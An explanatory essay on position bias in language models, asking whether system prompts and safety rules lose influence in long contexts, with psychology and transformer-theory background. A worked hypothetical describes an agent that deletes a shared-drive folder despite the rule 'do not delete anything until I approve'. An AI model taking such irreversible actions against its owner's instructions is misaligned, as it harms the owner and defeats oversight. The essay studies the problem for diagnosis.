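# Do primacy and recency effects in language model context windows undermine instruction following and safety prompts?

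## Context windows, system prompts and four kinds of forgetting

The primacy effect is an advantage for items at the start of a list, and the recency effect is an advantage for items at the end. In psychology experiments, people recalling a list of words remember the first and last words most often and the middle ones least, so a graph of recall against position is U-shaped. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can show a similar curve. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) describes the best-known case, a 2023 experiment in which researchers moved a relevant document to different positions in a long input and accuracy fell when the document was in the middle.

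The 2023 finding concerned facts, but much of a model's input consists of instructions, such as which tools to use, what to refuse, and when to stop and ask. Companies that build products on a model usually put their instructions before the user's first message, in a block called the system prompt. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, call this block the main lever that practitioners have over a model's behaviour. The 2023 finding leaves open whether an instruction's position changes how reliably a model follows it, and whether a safety rule at the top of a long session becomes less effective as more text follows it. If it does, a safety test on short prompts will overstate how safe the product is after three hours of use. The cause matters as much as the size of the effect, because moving a rule to a better position won't help if software has already removed it from the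 input.

### What the model receives

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. According to *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, this limit covers the system prompt, every message, documents, images, tool descriptions and whatever the tools return. It also covers the model's own output, including any extended reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic's newest models have room for a million tokens, the length of several novels, while some of its other models are limited to 200,000.

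A context window usually starts with the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far, including any documents added along the way, and then the latest message. Anthropic puts tool descriptions before the system prompt, according to its *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*. The opening block is often small compared with what follows. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session of Claude Code, a programming agent (a model that acts through tools as well as replying). In that session, the system prompt loads first, is never shown to the user, and takes up 4,200 of the window's 200,000 tokens.

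All these parts reach the model as one stream of text. When Anthropic introduced system prompts for Claude 2.1, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) noted with some surprise that the system prompt was just the text before the marker that opens the user's first turn. Anthropic promised that the model would follow this text more closely than later text. The model therefore has to learn in training to give the system prompt priority, and it can learn this imperfectly.

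Each time the model writes a token, it can draw on every earlier token in the window. The new token then joins the input and the process repeats. The model keeps no separate store of the conversation, so with every turn the application sends the whole history again, with the new message at the end. "Forgetting" is therefore a loose word for what goes wrong. A rule at the top of the input is as available to the model on turn sixty as it was on turn one, provided the application still sends it, but its influence on the output can change.

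### Measuring position bias

Position bias is a change in a model's output that comes from where a piece of text stands, with its content unchanged. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, give the definition a form that anyone can test. Take a question and a set of passages, only one of which contains the answer. Build several inputs from the same passages in different orders, so that the answering passage stands at a different place each time, and record the share of correct answers under each order. Writing e(π) for the accuracy under order π, they report

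Δ = max e(π) − min e(π),

the gap between the best position and the worst. A model indifferent to order would have a Δ near zero. In their document test each question came with 20 documents, and the one with the answer stood first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last, with 500 questions for each language.

Δ has no direction, so a model that favours the start of its input can have the same Δ as one that favours the end or one that is weak only in the middle. A more specific measure is the middle drop, which is accuracy with the key text in the middle minus accuracy with it at the end, in percentage points. A model that gets 65% right with the text in the middle and 80% with it at the end has a middle drop of −15.

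Chance also inflates Δ, since the best score minus the worst can never be negative. If a model with no position bias and a true accuracy of 70% answered a different set of 500 questions at each of five positions, its best and worst scores would differ by nearly five points on average. Using the same questions at every position, as Li and colleagues do, reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it, so a Δ of two or three points is weak evidence of position bias.

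The same design works for instructions. The key text becomes a rule, and the measure becomes the compliance rate, the share of opportunities on which the model follows the rule. A rule against deleting files is tested only when the task gives the model some reason to delete one, so a perfect score on tasks that never do doesn't show that the model follows the rule. According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), length and difficulty also affect task scores, which makes it harder to estimate how a model itself weighs positions. A curve from one task at one length may look quite different at another length.

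### Prompted safety and trained safety

A safety prompt is the part of a prompt that states what the model must refuse, avoid or ask permission for. Companies also train commercial models to behave safely in ways that no prompt mentions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes down how its models should behave, trains them toward that description and tests them against it. Developers and users cannot override some of these rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb.

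Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Trained behaviour has no position in the input, so it can't end up in the middle or drop out of a summary. A long conversation may still weaken it, but not because of where a rule appears in the input.

Prompts provide instructions that training can't. OpenAI acknowledges that no training process covers every situation and that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, asks for better judgment in situations that instructions don't address, but a model can't use judgment to work out that the owner of a particular folder wants to approve each deletion, so someone has to write that down. Other prompts are meant to suppress habits left over from training. Willison (2025),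 in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading Anthropic's published system prompts as a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to. If such a prompt loses influence, the model returns to the old habit.

Safety training and safety prompts overlap, which can mislead experiments on prompt position. If a model already refuses a request because of its training, moving the safety prompt will change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that position doesn't affect safety. The experiment also needs a condition with no safety prompt, to show that the prompt has an effect.

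Usama and Chang give a reason to take this seriously. They ran 17 open models under 20 different system prompts and counted the layers (successive stages of processing) in which each model's internal activity changed noticeably. In the models of up to 14 billion parameters, prompts that assigned a persona changed about half of the layers on average. Safety prompts changed 7% of layers, hardly more than the 5% for near-empty prompts, and a prompt announcing that the model had no restrictions produced almost the same pattern across layers as the safety prompts. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts without deeply acting on them. But the results would be similar if training had already determined how the models behave, leaving the prompts little to change.

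### Four failures behind one deleted folder

Suppose someone sets up an agent to tidy a shared drive and opens its instructions with "do not delete anything until I approve". Three hours later, the agent deletes a folder without asking. The owner will probably say the agent forgot the rule, which could mean any of the following.

| Failure | What happened to the rule | Comparison that identifies it |
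|---|---|---|
| Weak use because of position | It was in the input, at a place where text has less influence | Move the rule; keep the wording and the total length |
| Decline with total length | It stayed where it was while the input grew, and the model followed it less reliably | Lengthen the input with neutral text; keep the rule in place |
| Defeat by a later conflicting instruction | A later message asked for old folders to go, and the model acted on that | Replace the conflicting message with neutral text of equal length |
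| Removal from the input | Software dropped or summarised the part that contained it | Inspect the exact input that the model had before the deletion |

We can't tell these apart in an ordinary session. As the conversation grows, the input gets longer, the rule gets farther from the end, and more text that might compete with the rule accumulates, all at the same time.

In a live session, a rule in the system prompt stays at the start of the input however long the conversation runs. A rule that the owner types on turn thirty is at first the most recent text, but it moves toward the middle as more turns arrive. If instructions followed the same U-shaped curve as facts, the model would be more likely to miss the rule from turn thirty than the system prompt. Complaints that models "forget their system prompt" therefore fit the curve less neatly than people often assume.

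For a rule at the very start, total length and distance from the end are nearly the same. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) studies this situation, with the prompt at fixed positions and a varying context length. An experimenter can separate their effects by putting filler text before the rule in some trials and after it in others. Filler before the rule makes the input longer but leaves the rule as close to the end as it was, though the rule is no longer at the start.

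Length and conflict are harder to separate, because added text always has some content. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separates them by fixing the length of the input and the position of the key sentence, and changing only the surrounding text. The key sentence stated, for example, that the secret code of the river was 4821, and the model had to supply the code at the end. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random numbers, or many sentences in the same form, some of which gave the river a different code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. With the competing sentences, it answered between 11% and 21% correctly at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu used one artificial task and no model with more than 3 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence of how a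 current assistant treats a rule. The design still applies to the case of the shared drive, where three hours of file listings would be fairly neutral text but forty messages in which the owner approved the deletion of other folders would not.

Even neutral filler, if poorly chosen, can produce the decline that an experiment is meant to measure. Some researchers have tried to isolate the effect of length by hiding the filler from the model while still counting its positions. Liu found that this lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. About 4,000 tokens of blank space also lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 59% to 36%.

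When instructions conflict, measurement can't determine which one should win. OpenAI ranks instructions by the authority of their source, and the higher-ranked one prevails. Anthropic puts system instructions above the user's, and a later system message above an earlier one. If the owner of the drive adds a system message saying that duplicates can now be deleted, that message should replace the original rule. If the request to delete comes from a note inside one of the files, the original rule should still apply. A model that always follows the latest instruction would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, so researchers have to decide what counts as compliance before they score anything. They can also swap the order of the two instructions. A model that follows whichever comes last shows a recency effect, while one that follows the same instruction in both orders is responding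 to its content or source.

It makes sense to check for removal first, because doing so takes no experiment and the other three explanations apply only if the rule was still there. Anthropic describes two ways early text can be removed. Chat applications can discard the oldest messages as new ones arrive, and compaction replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that work can continue. After compaction, the rule might survive word for word, shrink to a remark that the owner is careful about deletions, or disappear. Checking requires a record of what the application actually sent, because the owner's screen may still show every message after the software has stopped sending some of them.

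## What people recall from word lists, and how far models resemble them

Psychologists have studied primacy and recency mainly through free recall, in which a person sees or hears a list of unrelated words, one at a time, and then writes down as many as possible in any order. This research would be a useful guide to writing prompts if language models missed instructions for the same reasons that people fail to recall words. A U-shaped curve can have different causes in people and in models, so the comparison depends on what produces it in people.

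### Murdock's curve, and what changes its two ends

The best-known version of the curve comes from an experiment Bennet Murdock published in 1962. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, 103 psychology students took part, in six groups of 15 to 19. Three groups saw a word every two seconds, in lists of 10, 15 or 20 words. The other three saw a word every second, in lists of 20, 30 or 40, so each slow list took as long as a fast list twice its length.

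Students recalled the first three or four words and about the last eight better than those in the middle. Between these, the recall curve was flat, though less noticeably in shorter lists. The recency effect still appeared in 40-word lists, where eight words are only a fifth of the total. It seems to have covered a fixed number of words rather than a fixed share of the list. Plots of a model's accuracy against position as a percentage of the input don't show this distinction.

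Glanzer and Cunitz showed in 1966 that different factors affect recall at the two ends of the curve. Simply Psychology describes one of their experiments, in which Army enlisted men saw lists of 20 common one-syllable nouns at one, two or three seconds per word, then had two minutes to write down what they remembered. At the slower speeds they recalled more words from the beginning and middle, but hardly more of the last few. Showing a word two or three times helped recall of the early words no more than showing it for longer.

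In the other experiment, the men saw 15-word lists, each followed by a digit. If the digit was zero, they started recalling at once. Otherwise, they first counted aloud from it for 10 or 30 seconds. Counting made the last words harder to remember, and 30 seconds of it removed the recency effect completely. Recall of the beginning and middle barely changed.

### Two memory stores

The standard explanation was that people have two memory stores. The short-term store holds a few recent items, and new items push out old ones. The long-term store holds far more, and words enter it through rehearsal, which means repeating them, silently or aloud, while the list continues. The first words get the most rehearsal because there are few other words to rehearse at that point. The last words are still in the short-term store when recall begins. Words in the middle have left the short-term store and were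 rehearsed too little to be secure in the long-term one.

Rehearsal is normally silent, so Rundus and Atkinson (1969), in *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, asked eight Stanford students to rehearse aloud and recorded them. Each list had 20 nouns, each shown on a card for five seconds. On average, the students repeated the first word during 6.5 of the 20 cards, compared with 3.0 for the tenth word and 1.0 for the last. The more often they had repeated a word, the more likely they were to recall it, and this was also true among words from the middle of the list.

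Students recalled 92% of the words they were repeating while the last card was showing. They recalled the last word no more often than the others in that group, which suggests that recency depended on what a student still had in mind and not on list position itself. These results are correlational, because the students chose which words to repeat and may have chosen the ones they found easiest to remember.

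Experiments that interfere with rehearsal give stronger evidence. *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context* (Howard and Kahana, 2001) cites several in which primacy almost vanished when people could not rehearse. It also cites studies that plotted recall against when a person last rehearsed each word, rather than when the word appeared. Those curves show recency but no primacy. Most of the human primacy effect therefore comes from people bringing early words back to mind later on.

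### Recency that survives a delay

An experiment meant to remove position effects challenged the two-store theory. *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm* (Poltrock and MacLeod, 1977) describes the method, in which people do 12 to 20 seconds of distracting work before and after every word and are told to rehearse only the current word. If they obey, the theory predicts a flat recall curve. There should be no primacy because no word gets extra rehearsal, and no recency because the work after the last word should clear the short-term store.

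The recall curve stayed U-shaped in three studies. Bjork and Whitten, who ran two of them, concluded in 1974 that the two-store account of free recall was "certainly incomplete, if not wrong".

Poltrock and MacLeod defended the theory by arguing that people adapt to the test they expect. They gave 60 students six lists of ten words, with 15 seconds of counting backwards by threes around each word. After three of the lists, some students had to recall the words and others to recognise them among new ones. The other three lists had no immediate test. At the end, everyone took a surprise test on all six lists.

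Students who had been studying for recall showed primacy, which persisted in the final test even when it tested only recognition, while students who had been studying for recognition showed none. Neither group showed recency, which appeared only in a second experiment with a recall test after every list. Poltrock and MacLeod concluded that primacy came from how people store words when they expect to recall them, and recency from a retrieval strategy that develops when every list has a test. Even if their defence of the two stores fails, the experiment shows that the shape of the curve depends on the task as well as on the order of the words.

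### Context drift

Howard and Kahana explain recency without a short-term store. In their theory, a person's mental context changes a little with each word, and each word becomes linked to the context in which it appeared. When recall begins, the current context acts as a cue, and it is most like the context of the latest words. The context changes according to this equation:

tᵢ = ρᵢ tᵢ₋₁ + β tᵢᴵᴺ

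- tᵢ is the context once word i has appeared, written as a vector (a list of numbers) whose length is always 1.
- tᵢ₋₁ is the context just before that word.
- tᵢᴵᴺ is what the word itself brings in, namely the settings in which the person has met it before.
- β sets how strongly each new word changes the context.
- ρᵢ sets how much of the old context remains, and takes whatever value keeps the length of tᵢ at 1. For a word that hasn't appeared for a long time, ρ = √(1 − β²).

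The theory measures how well the current context cues a word by how much that context overlaps with the word's own. In a list without repeats, the overlap is ρᵏ after k further words. A β of 0.402 best fitted Howard and Kahana's data, which makes ρ about 0.92. At the end of a 12-word list, the overlap would be 1 for the last word, 0.64 for the sixth from the end and 0.38 for the first.

The words then compete. If aᵢ is the overlap for word i, the probability of recalling that word first is

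P(i) = exp(2aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(2aⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over all the words on the list. A small τ turns slight differences in overlap into large differences in recall.

This competition is why recency can persist after a delay. Howard and Kahana fitted the theory to experiments in which people did arithmetic for 16 seconds after the list and, in one condition, also for 16 seconds between words. With arithmetic only at the end, people had seen the last word 16 seconds before recall began and the one before it about 17 seconds before, so the last word had little advantage. With arithmetic between words as well, those times were 16 and about 33 seconds, and the last word regained a clear advantage. The equations predict more recency in the second case for any values of β and τ.

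The theory does not depend on time itself. If nothing new arrives, tᵢᴵᴺ is zero and the context does not change, so an empty pause should not impair recall. Howard and Kahana cite experiments that agree with this. This independence from time makes their theory easier to apply to a language model, whose input is the same whether the user replies after a second or a week, as long as the application sends the same text.

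The theory also accounts for the order in which people recall words. After recalling one word, they tend to recall a neighbouring word from the list, more often the one that followed it than the one before. Recalling a word brings back its context, which resembles the contexts of its neighbours on both sides. It also brings back what the word itself added to the context, which is present only in the contexts of later words.

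Howard and Kahana acknowledge that their equations have no mechanism for primacy, and the equations fit recall of the first word on the list worst, both in immediate recall and after a simple delay. They attribute most of the effect to rehearsal, although a small advantage for the first word remains when people have little chance to rehearse.

### Training models on memory tests

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained language models on memory tests to see which kind of training produces each part of the curve. They used the designs of small and large versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. All three started with random parameters, so they had learned nothing from ordinary text. Each trained on 100,000 lists of 64 items, going through the whole set 25 times.

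In the free-recall task, a model had to reproduce all 64 words in any order. In the running-span task, it had to reproduce only the last n words, where a marker at the end of the list specified n, chosen at random from 1 to 7. Every running-span answer therefore included the last word, about one in seven included the seventh from the end, and none included anything earlier. A third version of the training required both answers for each list.

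For free recall, Salvatore and colleagues use "primacy" to describe the order of the models' answers, which tended to start with the first word and move forward. The models recalled nearly every word, wherever it stood in the list, whereas human primacy means that people are more likely to remember the early words at all. The models' order doesn't closely match people's either, because people who begin recalling straight after a list tend to start from the end, according to Howard and Kahana.

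Running span, which rewards memory for the last few words, produced recency, as expected. Combining it with free recall produced the U-shaped curve in both GPT-2 models, which recalled the two ends of the list better than the middle. They had recalled the middle almost perfectly when free recall was their only task. Llama still recalled almost everything, but began its answers from either end of the list. A further experiment replaced the words with single symbols and asked the models to continue a sequence taken from the list, which is closer to how language models normally train. Mixing questions about the whole list with questions about its end again gave a U-shaped curve, which was pronounced in the GPT-2 models and much shallower in Llama.

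Salvatore and colleagues interpret the curve as an adaptation to the demands of training and not simply a flaw. That seems right for recency, but the weak middle looks more like a result of limited capacity or training, since Llama met the same demands with hardly any loss. The study shows that one mixture of tasks is enough to produce the curve, and Salvatore and colleagues accept that others might be too. It doesn't establish what caused the curve in commercial models, which learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text.

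They also gave the free-recall task to two models of different designs. One was a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates an internal state. It recalled the beginning of the list almost perfectly and usually started its answer there. The other was T5, which uses an encoder to read the whole list and a decoder to write the answer. T5 recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start with any word.

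Salvatore and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction in which the models process text. In the recurrent network, as in GPT-2 and Llama, each word can influence only how the model processes later words, which gives the beginning an advantage. T5's encoder processes each word using the words both before and after it, so the beginning has no such advantage. The recurrent network and T5 both write their answers one token at a time, so the way they generate answers can't explain the difference. But they differ in many other ways, and a cleaner test would change only the reading direction within a single design.

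Another of their experiments resembles Glanzer and Cunitz's because one intervention affected the two tasks differently. In some layers of the trained models, the first token received a very large share of the attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier token). Disabling those layers harmed free recall, most of all at the beginning of the list, and removed the U-shaped curve from the GPT-2 models. It had no significant effect on running span. However, running span never requires recalling more than seven words, so it may simply be easier for a damaged model.

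### Recall in ready-made models

Models trained on ordinary text also show one of the human tendencies, moving forward through a list. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with prompts in which one token recurred among random ones. Each prompt ended with that token, and they measured how much probability the model gave to each token that had followed it earlier. They averaged the results over about 5,000 random prompts so that the meaning of particular words couldn't explain the pattern.

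All seven models favoured the tokens that had come straight after the repeated one, but they differed in which occurrence they favoured. Mistral favoured occurrences toward the end of the prompt, and Falcon-Mamba favoured those toward the beginning. Gemma favoured the middle when the token recurred only a few times and the end when it recurred more often, so a single human-like curve would not fit all three.

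In a second experiment, the prompt contained five short sequences, 200 random tokens apart, and ended with the start of one of them for the model to complete. According to the paper's abstract, models did worst on sequences in the middle. But according to its results section, four of the seven models generally did best on sequences near the end and worse on earlier ones, which is a recency effect without a primacy effect.

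The models' forward preference can be traced to induction heads, which are components of transformers, the design behind GPT-2, Llama and most current assistants. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Disabling the strongest of them reduced the preference for the following token more than disabling random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons. The median difference in probability was only about 0.004 percentage points, so the effect is fairly consistent but very small on this artificial task.

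### How far the analogy goes

The human research is more useful for designing experiments on models than for explaining their results. The clearest mismatch is rehearsal, the main cause of primacy in humans. A transformer doesn't go back over the start of a prompt while it reads the rest, but Salvatore and colleagues' models still favoured the beginning, so a similar advantage can have a different cause.

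Another difference is that a person in a free-recall experiment no longer has the list, while a model normally still has its whole prompt. This difference is smaller for three of the models that Bajaj and colleagues tested, which rely wholly or partly on a compressed running state instead of direct access to all the earlier text. But their position bias did not differ consistently from that of the transformers.

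The tasks also differ. People in word-list experiments only have to recall the words, but a model that can repeat "do not delete anything until I approve" still has to notice when the rule applies and act on it. Word lists contain no instructions, and no item cancels an earlier one, so the experiments can't predict what happens when a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. A model's position bias in recalling facts might not carry over to obeying rules either, just as Poltrock and MacLeod's students showed primacy when they had studied for one kind of test but not for another.

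Several of the human findings can still become tests of instruction following:

| Finding in people | Equivalent test on a model | Result that would support the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Recency covers about the last eight words, even in long lists | Measure compliance at several input lengths, by distance from the end in tokens | The advantage at the end covers a similar number of tokens at each length |
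| Distraction after the list removes recency, but distraction between the words as well brings it back | Put neutral text after a set of rules, then between the rules as well | The last rule loses its advantage, then regains it |
| Recall depends on when a person last rehearsed a word | Have a thinking model (one that reasons in writing before it answers) restate some early rules | Compliance depends on where the rule last appeared |
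| The test that people expect changes the curve | Say before the rules, or only after them, whether the model must list them or follow them | The curve changes when the model has the task in advance |

Other parallels are superficial. Slower presentation helps people recall words because it gives them time to rehearse, but a user's typing speed doesn't change how a model processes tokens. A chat application that discards its oldest messages resembles a short-term store in which new words push out old ones, but the software discards the messages, so their loss isn't evidence about the model's memory. The U-shaped curve alone is weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism, since even in people its two ends have different causes.

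An experimenter could test the effect of text between the rules without changing the total length by moving some neutral text from before the first rule into the gaps between rules. The last rule would stay the same distance from the end.

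## How a transformer comes to favour the first and last positions

Even an untrained transformer favours the start of its input, although transformers don't rehearse. Two features of the design are enough to give both ends an advantage. A simplified network with four tokens and two layers is small enough to work through by hand. Two common arguments apply properties of untrained networks to trained assistants, but both are weaker than they seem.

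### Attention, the causal mask and residual connections

A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For token i, the layer computes a score sᵢⱼ for each token j it can use, based on how relevant j is to i. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

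The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each token's value vector, which holds the information that token passes on, by the token's weight and adds up the results. Real models have several attention heads in each layer, each with its own scores.

The causal mask limits the sum to token i and the tokens before it. Every later token can therefore attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself.

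A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each token keeps a copy of what it had before. In an untrained network the parameters are random, so the attention scores are close to zero on average and the attention weights are roughly equal. Token 3, for example, gives about a third of its weight to each of the first three tokens.

### A four-token example

Start with equal weights and no residual connections. After one layer, the fourth vector contains a quarter of each token, so no position has an advantage. The second layer averages the four vectors that the first layer produced. The first of these is entirely token 1, the second is half token 1 and half token 2, the third is a third of each of the first three tokens, and the fourth is a quarter of each. The last token's content is then:

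- from token 1: ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.521
- from token 2: ¼ × (½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.271
- from token 3: ¼ × (⅓ + ¼) = 0.146
- from token 4: ¼ × ¼ = 0.063

This is primacy. Token 1 contributes to all four of the vectors that the second layer averages, and token 4 to only one.

If each layer is half copy and half attention, a quarter of the last token's content after two layers comes from copying twice, which leaves only token 4. Half comes from copying once and attending once, and each token contributes 0.25 of that half. The remaining quarter comes from attending twice, which gives the shares above.

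- from token 1: ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.521 = 0.255
- from token 2: ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.271 = 0.193
- from token 3: ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.146 = 0.161
- from token 4: ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.063 = 0.391

The curve is now U-shaped, but its shape depends on the balance between copying and attention. Over 24 layers, a realistic depth for a small model, the same arithmetic gives very different results for two balances.

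| Layers | Attention's share of each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 24 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 5% | 0.296 | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.400 |

### Theories of full-sized networks

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of the table's first row. If a network has attention but no residual connections, and its parameters stay within fixed bounds, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. Real models don't behave like this, and theories published in 2026 add residual connections.

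*Lost in the Middle at Birth* gives exact formulas for the untrained case. With attention alone and H layers, the influence of a token at position x, measured as a fraction of the input's length, is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

With one layer, each input token's influence on the last token is the same at every position. With two or more, it rises without limit toward the start of the input. Residual connections add a spike at the final token. The theory assumes equal attention weights and leaves out the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. To test it, researchers gave 2,048 tokens to an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer open model, and measured how much a small change to each input token altered the last token's final vector. The rank correlation between theory and measurement was 0.99.

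In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) studied trained models and described three forces that shift influence between positions. The causal mask shifts it toward the start, while residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it toward the end. Their proofs assume that later tokens attend, on the whole, to later positions, which was very nearly true in the models they checked. They estimated the balance between attention and copying through the residual connections for each layer from the sizes of the vectors, rather than fixing it in advance.

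Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the predicted and measured influence of each position in 30 combinations of model and text collection, using models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. Their error measure is the average distance that the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the input's length. The error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half balance and 0.09 for the estimated balance. The third row of the table shows why the half-and-half balance does so badly in deep networks. When the researchers strengthened or weakened attention in six models, the theory predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

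This is good evidence that the design shapes how much influence each position has in trained models, though training partly sets the balance between copying and attention. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how their influence curves relate to failures to find information. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows that neither the causal mask nor residual connections force a U-shape under every setting of a model's parameters. A residual connection can preserve an advantage for the end, but doesn't create one by itself.

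### Position encodings and attention sinks

Most transformers also use a position encoding, which tells attention how far apart two tokens are. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. Each layer then favours nearby tokens, but information can still travel a long way in many short steps. For a penalty of m per token and t layers, Wu and colleagues put the peak of influence at a distance of

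x* = t / (eᵐ − 1).

With m = 0.1, the peak is about 114 tokens back in a 12-layer network and 228 in a 24-layer one. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) also derives a U-shape using a recency bias of this kind. That theory does not cover RoPE, a method common in recent models that rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues find that RoPE favours nearby tokens much more weakly than ALiBi does. In the untrained Qwen2-0.5B, removing RoPE left the U-shape almost unchanged.

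Trained transformers often give a large share of their attention to the first token regardless of its meaning, which makes that token an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) offers one explanation. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. The proof uses a task where a model must output the average of past tokens when a trigger appears and zero otherwise. A one-layer softmax model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on one fixed token whenever there is no trigger. A version whose weights didn't have to add up to 1 solved the task without a sink. Sinks are harder to remove from larger models. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding a dedicated sink to a model, after which the first token still attracted heavy attention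 in several heads.

A sink looks like strong primacy but may contribute little to the head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in five open models the sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times smaller than others in the same head. But *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes sinks that carry information and broadcast it to other tokens. Either way, a sink on the first token, which is often just a marker that opens the input, doesn't mean the model gives extra attention to a rule several hundred tokens into the system prompt.

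### Measurements layer by layer, and a model without attention

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* measured how much each position contributed to predicting the next word at every layer of four trained models, using inputs only ten words long. In early layers, the last two words accounted for 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% if all words had counted equally. This share grew with depth until, in the final layer, nearly everything depended on the last word. The advantage for the first words was small and faded after the early layers. Shuffling the words barely changed how much each position contributed.

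These results seem to contradict the theories, in which depth favours the start, but the study measured the importance of each position's vector inside the network. By the later layers, the last vector already contains information from earlier words. The model also makes its prediction from that vector, so importance has to end up there. With 50-word inputs the middle became weaker, but these inputs are still far shorter than a working session.

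Attention isn't necessary for a U-shape either. Mamba, a recurrent design, updates a running state with each new token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the new input, Bₜ controls how much of it enters the state, and Aₜ controls how much of the old state remains. After 50 steps, 0.5% of an input's contribution is left if Aₜ is 0.9 at every step, compared with 95% if it is 0.999. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. The model was most accurate on statements at the start and end of the list.

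They traced primacy to a small set of channels (separate parts of the state) with A close to 1. Blocking the first statement from these channels sharply reduced recall of it, while blocking it from randomly chosen channels had little effect. Inserting random tokens between the list and the question reduced accuracy for all statements, especially recent ones.

### Does a starting bias limit a trained model?

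The U-shape exists before training, but it matters only if training fails to remove it. An untrained network also can't complete a sentence, and training changes that. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* calls the effect a "structural inevitability", which can suggest that trained models must keep it, but the paper also states that the bias isn't insurmountable.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training fails to even out the influence of different positions. In Qwen2-0.5B, the most influential position had roughly 100 times the influence of the least influential before training, and roughly 1,000 times afterwards. But this measures sensitivity to small changes, averaged over many texts, and doesn't show whether the model can find a particular sentence. In some recent large models, accuracy varies little with position.

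Targeted training can do much better. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an older open model, on 2,287 questions with 20 documents each. They put the document containing the answer in a random position, shuffled the others, and trained the model to give the same answer it produced from that document alone. They trained added parameters equal to about 0.25% of the model's total, which took 51 minutes on one GPU.

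On 735 new questions, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 61.1% when the answer was in the tenth document and from 58.0% to 65.7% when it was in the last, so the drop in the middle shrank from 11.3 to 4.6 points. Accuracy for the first document fell slightly, from 58.0% to 55.1%, which could be due to chance. Accuracy now increased from the first document to the last, and Ma and colleagues traced this slope to RoPE by changing its rotation step. RoPE therefore affected this trained model even though it made no difference in the untrained Qwen2-0.5B. The same method improved accuracy in the middle for all six models they tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters.

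Ma and colleagues also explain how training data can create position bias. The probability that a well-trained model should assign to document j being the one with the answer is

r(j) ∝ π(j) × (evidence from the documents' content and order),

where π(j) is how often the answer was in place j during training. If every place is equally likely and the other documents are shuffled, position provides no information and the best strategy is to ignore it. Search results usually arrive in ranked order, with the most convincing wrong documents near the top. A model trained on them should learn to distrust early documents. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on correct answers with documents in ranked order, it scored 53.3% with the answer first and 67.5% with it last. With shuffled documents, the scores were 62.2% and 65.3%.

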